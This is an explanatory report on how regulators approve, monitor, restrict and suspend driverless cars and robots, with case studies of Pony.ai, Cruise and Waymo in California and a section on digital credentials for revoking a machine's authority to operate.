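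The carmakers' trade association asked for five business days, instead of five calendar days, to report serious crashes, but NHTSA declined. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. NHTSA says it looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and complaints. It rejected independent verification of each report because that would delay the information.

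The dispute over secrecy concerns three items that companies may ask NHTSA to withhold: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes the rest, except for personal information. These three items are among the most useful for checking a safety claim. If ten crashes followed an update, readers would struggle to notice the pattern without knowing the software version.

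A written account may reveal how a system works, so the companies have a reasonable case for removing some passages. A yes-or-no answer about the ODD seems much less likely to reveal a trade secret. NHTSA could publish a consistent code in place of each software version's name, so outsiders could group crashes by version without learning anything else about it.

Near misses may need different treatment from crashes. NHTSA refused to require reports of them because of the burden. Publicity is another obstacle, because a company that reported 500 near misses would look worse than one that reported none. In American aviation, NASA has long run a confidential system for such reports, and it removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A similar system for driverless vehicles and robots could collect near-miss reports confidentially while crash reports stay public.

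## Keeping an approval valid after changes

Correcting the cause of an incident usually means changing the machine, its software or the place where it works. But an approval and the evidence behind it cover a particular system in a particular setting. The warehouse robot's certificate, for example, lists the software versions and the scanner setting. This restriction causes little trouble for a conventional machine that stays the same for years. A developer may retrain a vision model every month, though, and a robotaxi company may want to open in several new cities a year.

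The effects of retraining are also hard to confine. An engineer who edits one line of a conventional program can often show which functions depend on that line. Retraining can adjust every weight in a network, so a model retrained to detect people in reflective capes may become worse at detecting people who crouch.

### From a proposed change to a full release

Suppose the robot's developer has retrained the vision model on images of pickers in capes. The developer first *describes the change*, noting that the weights and training images are new but the camera, scanner and route planner are the same.

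The next step is to *trace the affected claims* through the safety case. The claims about the training images and the miss rate depend directly on the model, but the stopping-distance claim does not, because the scanner triggers the stop. Effects on timing are easier to overlook. If the new model needs more computing time, the AI computer may send its regular signal to the safety controller too late, and the robot will stop for no visible reason.

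The developer then *reruns the affected tests* and compares the two versions case by case. On 10,000 recorded passes, the old model missed ten people and the new one misses seven. If four of those seven are crouching people whom the old model detected, retraining has introduced a new weakness despite the lower total. The test set also has to change over time. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that manufacturers can overfit to known scenarios and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising them.

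Before the new model controls anything, the developer can run it in *shadow mode*, in which it processes live images while the old model still guides the robot. This is an easy way to find errors, but it can't show how the new model's decisions would affect what happens next.

The first real *release* goes to five of the fifty robots, spread across all areas and shifts. Together they make 1,000 passes a day, so at the old miss rate they would miss about one person a day. A single day without a miss is therefore weak evidence that the new model is no worse. The developer would expect about ten misses over ten days, and decides in advance to withdraw the new model if there are more than 15. A model with the old miss rate would exceed that limit by chance about 5% of the time, while one that misses twice as many people would exceed it about 84% of the time.

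If the comparison is favourable, the developer *expands* the release in stages. Otherwise it *rolls back* the robots to the old version, which it has kept ready. In October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of its supervised driving software to a limited group of drivers and withdrew it within about a day, because some cars were reacting to vehicles that did not exist. Rolling back also restores the old version's faults, so the warehouse would have to keep the capes locked away until the developer had a better model.

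### Which changes need permission

The law may require permission for a change that engineers consider minor, or none for one that replaces most of the software.

| Rule | What triggers a new review | Does retraining alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| California deployment permit | Any of seven changes, mostly to where, when and how the vehicles run | No |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | An update that affects a type-approved system | Yes, if the approval depends on that software |
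| EU Machinery Regulation | An unplanned change that creates a hazard or raises a risk and needs certain new protective measures | Usually not |
| US medical device rules | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Often, unless an approved plan covers it |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists the seven changes. A manufacturer must apply again before it:

- changes or adds a level of automation;
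- adds a type of road;
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph;
- adds a geographic area;
- removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog;
- adds a make or model of vehicle;
- changes the days or hours of operation.

The application must include an updated description of the safety case and at least 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. A hundred cars each driving 250 miles a day would cover 25,000 miles in one day, so the paperwork and the wait probably matter more to a large company than the mileage. The department has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete and another 30 to list its deficiencies. Covington advises manufacturers to allow for this delay when they plan operational or technical changes.

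Most of the seven items on the list concern the operational design domain (ODD), which is easy for a regulator to check. But the list leaves out the software that drives the car. A company could replace its entire driving model without a new application, as long as it added no undisclosed functions. It could also raise the top speed from 35 to 50 mph, which would roughly double the car's kinetic energy, but it would need approval to run for an extra hour on Sundays. The department might still notice a bad update afterwards, because it receives regular operating data.

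The UN rules are stricter about software. Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to have an audited process for managing updates, including checking whether each update affects an approved system. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The EU has made the regulation part of its whole-vehicle approval, according to EUR-Lex.

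An identification number links the software to each approval it affects. An update to automated lane keeping might also alter steering and braking, so the manufacturer would have to check several approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a proposed clarification that would require a separate number for every approval assessed during an update to a registered vehicle, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. These numbers would help a crash investigator establish which approved version a car was running.

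According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a UN working party considered a new version of AI software subject to approval if the vehicle's approval depends on it, and the car makers' representative agreed. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the new rules for driverless vehicles also require processes for software updates and that manufacturers must report unauthorised modifications.

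The meaning of *substantial modification* in EU law depends on the product. Under the AI Act, it is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new assessment. The Commission's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on how to apply this, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

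For the warehouse robot, machinery law matters more. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex where sector law governs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up text of the earlier proposal, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that part. The Act's duties for high-risk systems therefore do not apply directly even to a robot that relies on its vision model to stop.

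A digital change to a machine is substantial under the Machinery Regulation if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or raises a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. Retraining the model to recognise capes would not qualify. But if the warehouse company installed its own software to make the robots drive faster, and this required a new protective device and changes to the safety controller, the company would take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part it had changed, and perhaps for the whole robot.

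### Approving future changes in advance

Under US medical device law, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the changes it expects to make (such as retraining), how it will test them and what results they must achieve. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

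The FDA (2025) authorised such a plan for Moon Surgical's Maestro, a robot with two motorised arms that hold the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. Its ScoPilot feature uses a learned model to find instruments in the video and, at the surgeon's command, moves the camera to follow a chosen one. The plan allows two changes. Moon Surgical may retrain the model to recognise existing classes of instrument more accurately and across more brands, and it may add one new class, the cautery hook.

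Each new version must pass the same kinds of tests as the original, with equivalent performance measures. Moon Surgical tested the original on separate videos that included brands absent from training. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to meet the specification for both precision (the share of the model's detections that were correct) and recall (the share of the tools it found). Using the lower end is a sensible safeguard against passing a small test by luck, because a small test set gives a wide interval. A Moon Surgical employee installs each update, and users receive release notes and a new manual.

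The plan is persuasive largely because it is narrow. It leaves the robot's speed limits, torque limits and brakes unchanged, so they still restrain the arm if the retrained model mistakes one tool for another. If Moon Surgical wanted the camera to choose which tool to follow, it would probably need a new application. But the public summary does not give the required scores, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

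Such plans are optional. The FDA (2025) entry for the da Vinci SP, a surgical robot cleared in December 2025, lists no authorised plan. A plan also helps little with changes that nobody foresaw. The robot's developer could have planned to retrain the model for new clothing, but probably could not have planned for a customer moving the robots outdoors.

### How much the old evidence still counts

After a change, a developer would like to keep using years of safe operation as evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the usual practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it, and their method gives it partial weight instead. In their example of a car that goes from winter to summer driving, each old scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a new one.

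The assessor's starting judgements were 80% confidence in a low failure rate for each season and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Many different sets of beliefs fit those judgements. Within each set, every possible pair of a winter failure rate *x* and a summer rate *y* receives a weight:

weight = (prior probability of *x* and *y*) × (1 − *x*)^*m* × (1 − *y*)^*n*

The last two factors are the probabilities of completing *m* winter and *n* summer scenarios without a failure. The confidence that summer driving is safe enough is the share of the total weight on pairs with an acceptable summer rate. The method calculates this confidence for every permitted set of beliefs and reports the lowest value. Even before any summer driving, 500 failure-free winter scenarios raise the lowest value slightly above the initial 80%.

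The published percentages look too high, however. Suppose the assessor gives an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over one in 1,000. These beliefs can satisfy all the starting judgements. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, Bayes' rule gives

0.8 × 0.980/(0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 0.827

This is below the 84.4% that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report as the minimum. They omit the proof of their theorem, so a reader can't tell why the figures differ. Giving old evidence much less weight is still reasonable, but an assessor should ask for the full derivation before accepting these figures in a safety case.

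The method also assumes that the car stays the same, and its developers leave software updates to future work. Updates are harder because an update can introduce faults that did not exist during earlier driving. Suppose long experience has established that the old vision model misses one person in 1,000, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that retraining has raised this to one in 100. No amount of driving with the old model can reduce that 10%, but about 265 passes with the new model without a miss would cut it to 1%. The five trial robots make that many passes in about a quarter of a day, but if the fault appeared only with capes, all 265 would have to be passes with people in capes.

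### Machines that learn while they work

A machine that keeps learning in use goes through none of these steps. If each of the fifty robots adjusted its own model every night, the warehouse would soon have fifty different systems, none of them tested. A robot that worked mostly in empty aisles might become worse at recognising people. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts in the UN working party raised this problem years ago and distinguished learning in an individual vehicle from learning across a fleet.

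Approvals therefore usually require developers to *freeze* the model, keeping its weights fixed between releases. Sandhu and colleagues note that the new UN framework for driverless vehicles assumes the vehicles will not learn on the road in ways that change how they drive. Industry has mostly accepted this. CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and car makers, submitted *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) for discussion at the UN, where one expert praised it for highlighting the practice of developing, testing, freezing and then deploying software.

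Robots with frozen weights can still benefit from central retraining. They record difficult cases, the developer retrains one model, and every robot receives the same tested version. But all fifty robots repeat the same mistake until the next release. A robot's behaviour can also change while its weights stay frozen, because a new map can send it down a different aisle. California requires manufacturers to keep their maps current as roads change, so map updates need their own checks.

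Limited learning during operation can be acceptable if conventional software restricts its effects. The warehouse robot could learn from its own stops how well its brakes grip, and use this only to lengthen its protective zone. A wrong estimate would cause unnecessary stops but could never make the zone too short. Setting a similar limit is much harder for a model that is learning what a person looks like.

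### Delayed fixes and new faults

The main objection to re-approval is that it delays fixes for known faults. Suppose a fault in a robotaxi fleet injures one person every four weeks, and the company has a fix ready. During a twelve-week review, the fault would injure three people on average. If the company released the fix immediately, it might have a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that injured two people a week until the company withdrew the fix after three weeks. The expected number of injuries from the new fault would be 0.05 × 2 × 3 = 0.3, a tenth of the number expected during the review.

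The objection is strong for urgent fixes, and companies such as Waymo have carried out recalls through software updates. But if an update only made the ride smoother, there would be no safety benefit to justify the same 5% risk. The 5% is also the company's own estimate, and a team under pressure to end a run of bad publicity may underestimate the risk. Review should therefore take longer for updates that add capabilities than for narrow repairs.

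California's rules partly reflect this. Manufacturers must certify that they will provide updates at least annually or as necessary to improve safety, and they may not let a privately owned car drive itself until it has the available validated updates. They need a new application to remove a restriction but not to add one. The rule on operating hours is less well designed because it does not distinguish between longer and shorter hours, and a company that wanted to stop driving at night after a crash should not have to wait for permission.

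The company can often remove the danger before it has a permanent fix. The warehouse took back the capes on the afternoon it discovered the problem, and a robotaxi company can route its cars around a junction or slow them down within hours. These restrictions lose the company some business, but they give engineers and reviewers time to check the permanent fix. They also need a quick check of their own because they can create new hazards, such as a slower car provoking dangerous overtaking.

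## Restricting, suspending and restoring permits

When a company finds a fault, it can restrict its own machines until it has a fix. If it doesn't restrict them, or the fix fails, a regulator may have to intervene. California is the best example because the state rewrote its enforcement powers in April 2026 and used the new ones against Waymo less than seven months later.

### From a question to a lost permit

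| Response | What triggers it | Who decides | The company's chance to object | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | An incident, a complaint or a suspected breach | California DMV | Its written answer | A full answer |
| Voluntary reduction | The company's own concern, or pressure from a regulator | The company | It can decline | The company's decision |
| Targeted restriction | A problem that does not require suspension, or an imminent hazard | California DMV | A hearing | Evidence that the company has fixed the problem |
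| Suspension | A breach, misleading information or an unreasonable risk, among others | California DMV | A hearing | The same |
| Revocation | The same grounds as suspension | California DMV | A hearing | The same, if the DMV agrees to withdraw it |
| Recall | A safety defect or a breach of federal standards | The manufacturer, or NHTSA by order | A chance to argue before NHTSA orders it | A remedy for every affected vehicle |
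| Withdrawal of type approval | Vehicles that do not match the approved type or the rules | The authority that granted the approval | Depends on national law | Restored conformity or a new approval |

The mildest response is a formal written request for information. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the adopted rules for commercial services, a credible report on social media can prompt one, as can a notice of noncompliance from the police. Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue such a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If the DMV requests information, the company must supply whatever it asks for, such as video, the software version and details of any fix. The company has a "reasonable time" to answer, which the DMV can shorten if it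 suspects an imminent hazard. Failing to answer is a ground for suspension, which gives the DMV some leverage to see evidence that the company left out of its safety case description.

A targeted restriction can limit the number of cars, or the areas, hours, types of road or weather in which they run. The DMV can also require a test driver or support worker on board.

The California DMV can suspend or revoke a permit on the same grounds, and it can lift a suspension or withdraw a revocation once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. California permits have no expiry date, so the department cannot end one by refusing to renew it.

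A recall is a federal procedure and does not directly affect the permit. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy, which is often a software update for a robotaxi company that owns all its cars. The cars may keep running in the meantime, but California lets the DMV immediately suspend vehicles with an open recall of their driving software. This is a sensible safeguard, but it could tempt a company to delay declaring a defect until it has a fix.

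### Who hears the company's side

The DMV ordinarily gives 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit. If the company requests a hearing within ten days, the DMV must hold it before the order takes effect, and the order is delayed if the DMV has not decided by then.

An immediate order takes effect before any hearing. The company has five days to request one, the DMV has up to 21 more days to hold it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. A company could therefore lose nearly four weeks of business to a mistaken order, but if the order waited for the hearing, an imminent hazard could stay on the road for just as long.

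A more serious weakness is that the DMV's director, or an officer chosen from the department's staff, conducts the hearing, so the department is judging its own order. An outside administrative judge would be fairer and need not be any slower.

### Type approval, Britain and machines without permits

Under the UN's 1958 agreement, a country that finds that approved vehicles do not meet the rules informs the authority that granted the approval. That authority must have the fault corrected and can withdraw the approval if necessary. If the fault threatens road safety, other countries can forbid the sale and use of the vehicles in their territory. Because a single approval allows sales in many countries, an authority may hesitate to withdraw it over a fault that appears on only one type of road.

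Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has more intermediate steps. The government can demand information, order a company to comply or to put right the harm it has caused, impose fines, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Much of this still depends on detailed regulations.

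The warehouse robot has no operating permit to suspend. In the EU, a market surveillance authority can order its developer to correct, withdraw or recall the model, and a labour inspector can stop one warehouse from using it. A drone operator in the "specific" category is more like a robotaxi company because the aviation authority can limit or suspend its authorisation to fly.

### Pony.ai: a rounding error and a lost permit

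In October 2021 a rounding error switched off the driving system of a Pony.ai test car in California, and the car crashed. The DMV soon took away the company's permission to test without a driver. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes this as a revocation, although press reports at the time called it a suspension.

Pony.ai corrected the code immediately. The fault affected only three vehicles, and NHTSA considered the recall remedy sufficient without permanently removing the cars from the road. California was slower to restore permission. By the end of 2022 the company could test there again, but only with a safety driver, and after a further dispute over safety violations by its drivers. It has since moved its operations out of the state.

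Both regulators had a reasonable position. NHTSA had to decide whether the company had fixed a particular defect, and the company had fixed it. The DMV had reason to worry about the design, because correcting one rounding error does not explain why a diagnostic function could switch off a moving car's driving system without bringing the car to a safe stop. But the DMV had no power to let the cars run without drivers on slow, quiet streets while it investigated.

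### Cruise: half the fleet, then all of it

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run paid robotaxis in San Francisco at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the power to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, but instead it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

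Such an agreement is quick and needs no hearing. However, halving the fleet only halves the expected number of dangerous events, because each remaining car is as likely as before to make a mistake.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

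Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose the second movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise told the press it had shared the video swiftly and proactively. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had intended to show regulators the whole video, that poor internet connections had probably interfered with this at some meetings, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging.

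On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit, effective immediately, and issued a parallel order covering driverless testing. The legislative committee's paper uses the word "revoked" in one place, but the DMV's order uses "suspended". The department said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that the suspension had no set length and did not affect testing with a safety driver. To have the suspension lifted, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and soon halted its driverless service nationwide.

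The DMV suspended the deployment permit because, it said, the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The first ground was debatable, because the crash was unusual and a human driver had started it. The second was harder to address with a software update, because a regulator that relies on a company's account of its own evidence cannot easily assess a fix when it believes the company left out the worst part of a crash.

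In December 2023, after the suspension, Cruise cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its workforce. In late 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and the service never returned. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was probably not the only reason. Cruise also admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

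### Waymo: three rounds of the same problem

Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones in April 2026, when the DMV was about to gain the power to impose narrower restrictions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, covers the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) provides the details of the November recall.

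| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs six times | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has added operational safeguards |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 to 29 June | Waymo decides on a recall | All driverless vehicles in the recall receive new software |
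| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second closed-lane recall, for 4,488 vehicles | The cars stay off freeways because Waymo has no permanent fix |

In its first filing, Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These are functional insufficiencies; nothing in the cars had broken. The June update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its response to planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

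According to Quartz (2026), Waymo stressed in June that it had voluntarily restricted its freeway driving, notified regulators and chosen to file the recall. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, before the last vehicles had received the update. Holt (2026) reported the return in late July in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Rivers reports that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The spokesperson added that restrictions and corrective actions had already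 followed the May incidents.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. The order has no force outside California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas, three of them in other states (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Passengers and road workers in those three areas, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, therefore depended on Waymo's own decision to pause the rides.

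Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with officials to return to the freeways. The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety. Even if each entry into a closed lane had a 20% chance of injuring someone, eleven entries would cause no injuries about 9% of the time. The DMV was therefore right to act without waiting for a worker to be hit.

### Earlier recalls and fixes that may not have worked

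Waymo has narrowed its operations before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while it was still developing a permanent remedy.

Even a permanent remedy can fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had updated the affected cars before it filed the recall in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether an update from late 2025 worked, because most of the violations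 occurred after Waymo deployed it.

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

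### Why the all-or-nothing power was rarely used

The legislative committee counts only two DMV actions against driverless-car companies before its June 2026 hearing, one against Pony.ai and one against Cruise. It says the department used its power to suspend or revoke permits "sparingly". The August 2023 agreement with Cruise suggests why, since suspending the permit would have stopped every Cruise robotaxi in the state, including those driving well, over incidents that had mostly caused obstruction.

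The options available to a regulator affect how much evidence it needs before acting. Suppose a suspected hazard would cause $40 million of harm if it is real. Suspending the whole fleet would cost passengers, staff and the company $20 million, while keeping the cars off freeways would cost $2 million and remove the hazard equally well. Suspension is worth its cost only if the hazard has at least a 50% chance of being real, but the freeway restriction is worth its cost at 5%. A regulator that can only suspend the fleet therefore has to wait for much stronger evidence, which may come only when someone is injured.

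Suspending a permit can also make travel less safe. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. If those rides average five miles and Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, replacing them all with human-driven trips would involve about eight more vehicles a week in injury crashes. The real figure would probably be lower, because some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, and the comparison may overstate the difference. Still, the added risk is a good reason not to suspend service on city streets because of a problem on freeways.

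The recall filed on 19 November appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet and had no permanent fix, so California's rule on open recalls would apparently have let the DMV suspend all of the company's cars in the state. A suspension would have added little protection against the closed-lane problem because the freeway restriction was already in place.

A regulator that can restrict permits may keep imposing small restrictions on a company that ought to lose its permit, or may impose them too readily because they seem minor. Even a modest restriction, such as a ban on freeway driving, can ruin a small company whose only route uses a freeway. The right to a hearing is therefore as important for a restriction as for a suspension.

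### A good average and a dangerous setting

Waymo's crash record and the DMV's finding can both be correct, because an average gives little weight to rare conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. If it also drove 1,000 miles a month through closed construction lanes, where its injury crash rate was 100 times the human average, it would have 0.38 more injury crashes a month. Its overall rate would rise only to about 0.74, so the company could still truthfully report that its cars crash much less than people do.

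Driving in closed lanes also puts different people at risk. Passengers get a faster trip, while road workers on foot are exposed to a car travelling at speed in a lane they reasonably believe is closed. A lower crash rate on city streets does not reduce the danger to these workers. Koopman's conditions would rule out this kind of shift in risk.

It is less clear that "freeways" is the right boundary. Cones, police traffic breaks, officers' hand signals and a school bus's stop arm all temporarily override the normal rules of the road. Waymo's cars have made mistakes with each of them, some on city streets. If these mistakes have a common cause, the freeway restriction would prevent the fastest and probably most dangerous ones but would not fix that cause. The DMV could ask Waymo for an analysis of all four types of incident together before deciding how far the restriction should reach.

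### What would justify a return

Under California's rules, Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data that describe how it has corrected the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. According to Sataua, Waymo will have to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Rivers reported that on 30 November the company was still working on a fix for closed lanes.

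The rules do not specify how much evidence is enough. Waymo had eleven incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, slightly more than one every four days. If it drove as much on freeways as before, eleven days without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its former level would take about 110 days without an incident. Both periods are too short, because incidents cluster when several cars reach the same closure.

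The number of closures that the cars encounter is more informative than the number of days or miles they drive, since a quiet month may have few roadworks. After 300 varied closures without an entry, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than about one closed lane in 100. That might still be too many for a large fleet, so Waymo would need several thousand encounters, or strong evidence from simulation in addition to the 300. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without exposing workers to an unsupervised car.

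The DMV could restore freeway access in stages. It could first allow driverless cars onto stretches with no planned roadworks, then add construction areas while limiting the size of the fleet, and remove the last limits only after the cars had handled a set number of construction areas without incident. Unplanned closures would remain a risk at the first stage, so remote staff would need to react quickly. If the department published the required numbers in advance, Waymo would know what it had to prove, and outsiders could judge whether a third return to the freeway was based on better evidence than the first two.

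## Withdrawing a machine's digital authority to operate

A suspension order binds a company, but its machines keep operating until someone changes what their software allows. Under California's rules, a manufacturer that loses its testing permit "shall cease all testing" on public roads (California DMV). The manufacturer then has to apply that decision to each car.

Suppose a labour inspector forbids the warehouse company to run its fifty picking robots. The inspector serves the order on the company, a manager enters it in the fleet software, and a server sends a message to every robot. The manager may be slow to enter the order, a robot may have no signal behind steel racks, or someone may send the robots a false order. Digital credentials help with the last two problems but not with delays by the manager.

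### Signatures, certificates and two ways to cancel them

A *digital signature* is a short code that the server computes from the text of the order using a private key, which it keeps secret. The robot checks the code with the matching public key, which anyone may know. If an attacker changes one character of the order, the check fails.

A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain machine until a certain date. An issuer that wants to cancel it early can publish a signed *revocation list*, but the list only works for those who have the latest copy. Alternatively, the issuer can use a short-lived credential, which lasts minutes or hours, and decline to renew it. This works even if the machine is out of contact.

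Identity and authorisation need separate credentials. Farrell, Housley and Turner (2010), in *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization*, compare an identity certificate to a passport and an authorisation certificate to an entry visa, which usually comes from a different authority and expires sooner. Robot 17 keeps its identity until the company scraps it, but its permission to work in the aisles may end this afternoon. If one certificate covered both, cancelling it to withdraw permission would also leave the robot unable to prove its identity when reporting that it had stopped.

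### What is in use

Some connected cars broadcast their position and speed by vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio, and sign each message so that others can trust it. They rotate through many temporary certificates to prevent tracking, so cancelling one is not enough. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American procedure. Investigators ask the certificate issuer which request produced the suspicious certificate. A registration office then blocks that car from getting new certificates, without revealing its long-term certificate to the investigators. Two other offices each supply a secret number for the revocation list, and other cars use these numbers to recognise the blocked car's remaining certificates.

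Delivering a full list of revoked certificates can take longer than a car's trip, according to *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020). Under the European standard, the car instead keeps its certificates until they expire and gets no new ones. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) points out that a car with a week's supply can keep using them for up to seven days after the decision to withhold new ones. With either method, other vehicles eventually ignore the car's messages, but the car can still drive.

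Access control in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, separates identity from permission. One authority signs each program's identity certificate, and another signs a file listing the data channels the program may use. In ROS 2's *Setting access controls*, a program that tries to use a channel outside its permissions fails to launch. But security is off by default, and the same certificate often serves as both authorities, so anyone who steals its key could create a false identity and grant it permissions. A check at launch can't stop a robot that is already moving, so the operator needs a separate stop command.

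Robotaxi companies can already send such commands to whole fleets, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to have remote staff who can immobilise a driverless car or move it as an emergency official directs.

These officials can also send an *emergency geofencing message*, which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. Under the state's Vehicle Code, published by FindLaw, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message. The official sets how long the restriction initially lasts and can extend it.

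The company has two minutes to instruct its cars, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 0.8 miles in that time, so it could enter the area before it receives the instruction. The department's first proposal (California DMV, 2025) would have prohibited driverless operation there until the public agency withdrew the message. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed. The weaker duty makes sense, because a car blocked in by fire engines should stay where it is. But in announcing the rules, the DMV said that cars inside the area must leave and that violations could lead to restrictions or suspension. A company therefore can't be sure how the department would treat a car that stayed.

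### What is only proposed

In *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024) propose that the authority regularly send a signed "heartbeat" containing the time and a short list of certificates to cancel. A protected chip in each car sets its clock from the heartbeats and locks its keys if one of its certificates is on the list. A dishonest owner could block the heartbeats, but the chip's clock would then stop, and other cars would soon reject the car's messages as out of date. If cars accept messages up to 30 seconds old, and their own clocks may be up to 30 seconds slow, cancellation takes effect within 60 seconds.

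Scopelliti and colleagues proved this limit for a formal model of the protocol. They have tested the design only in simulation. The simulation had 400 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, and a network that delivered just a fifth of the heartbeats on time. When attackers blocked every heartbeat that named them, the median cancellation took 32 seconds, and 99% took effect within 40 seconds.

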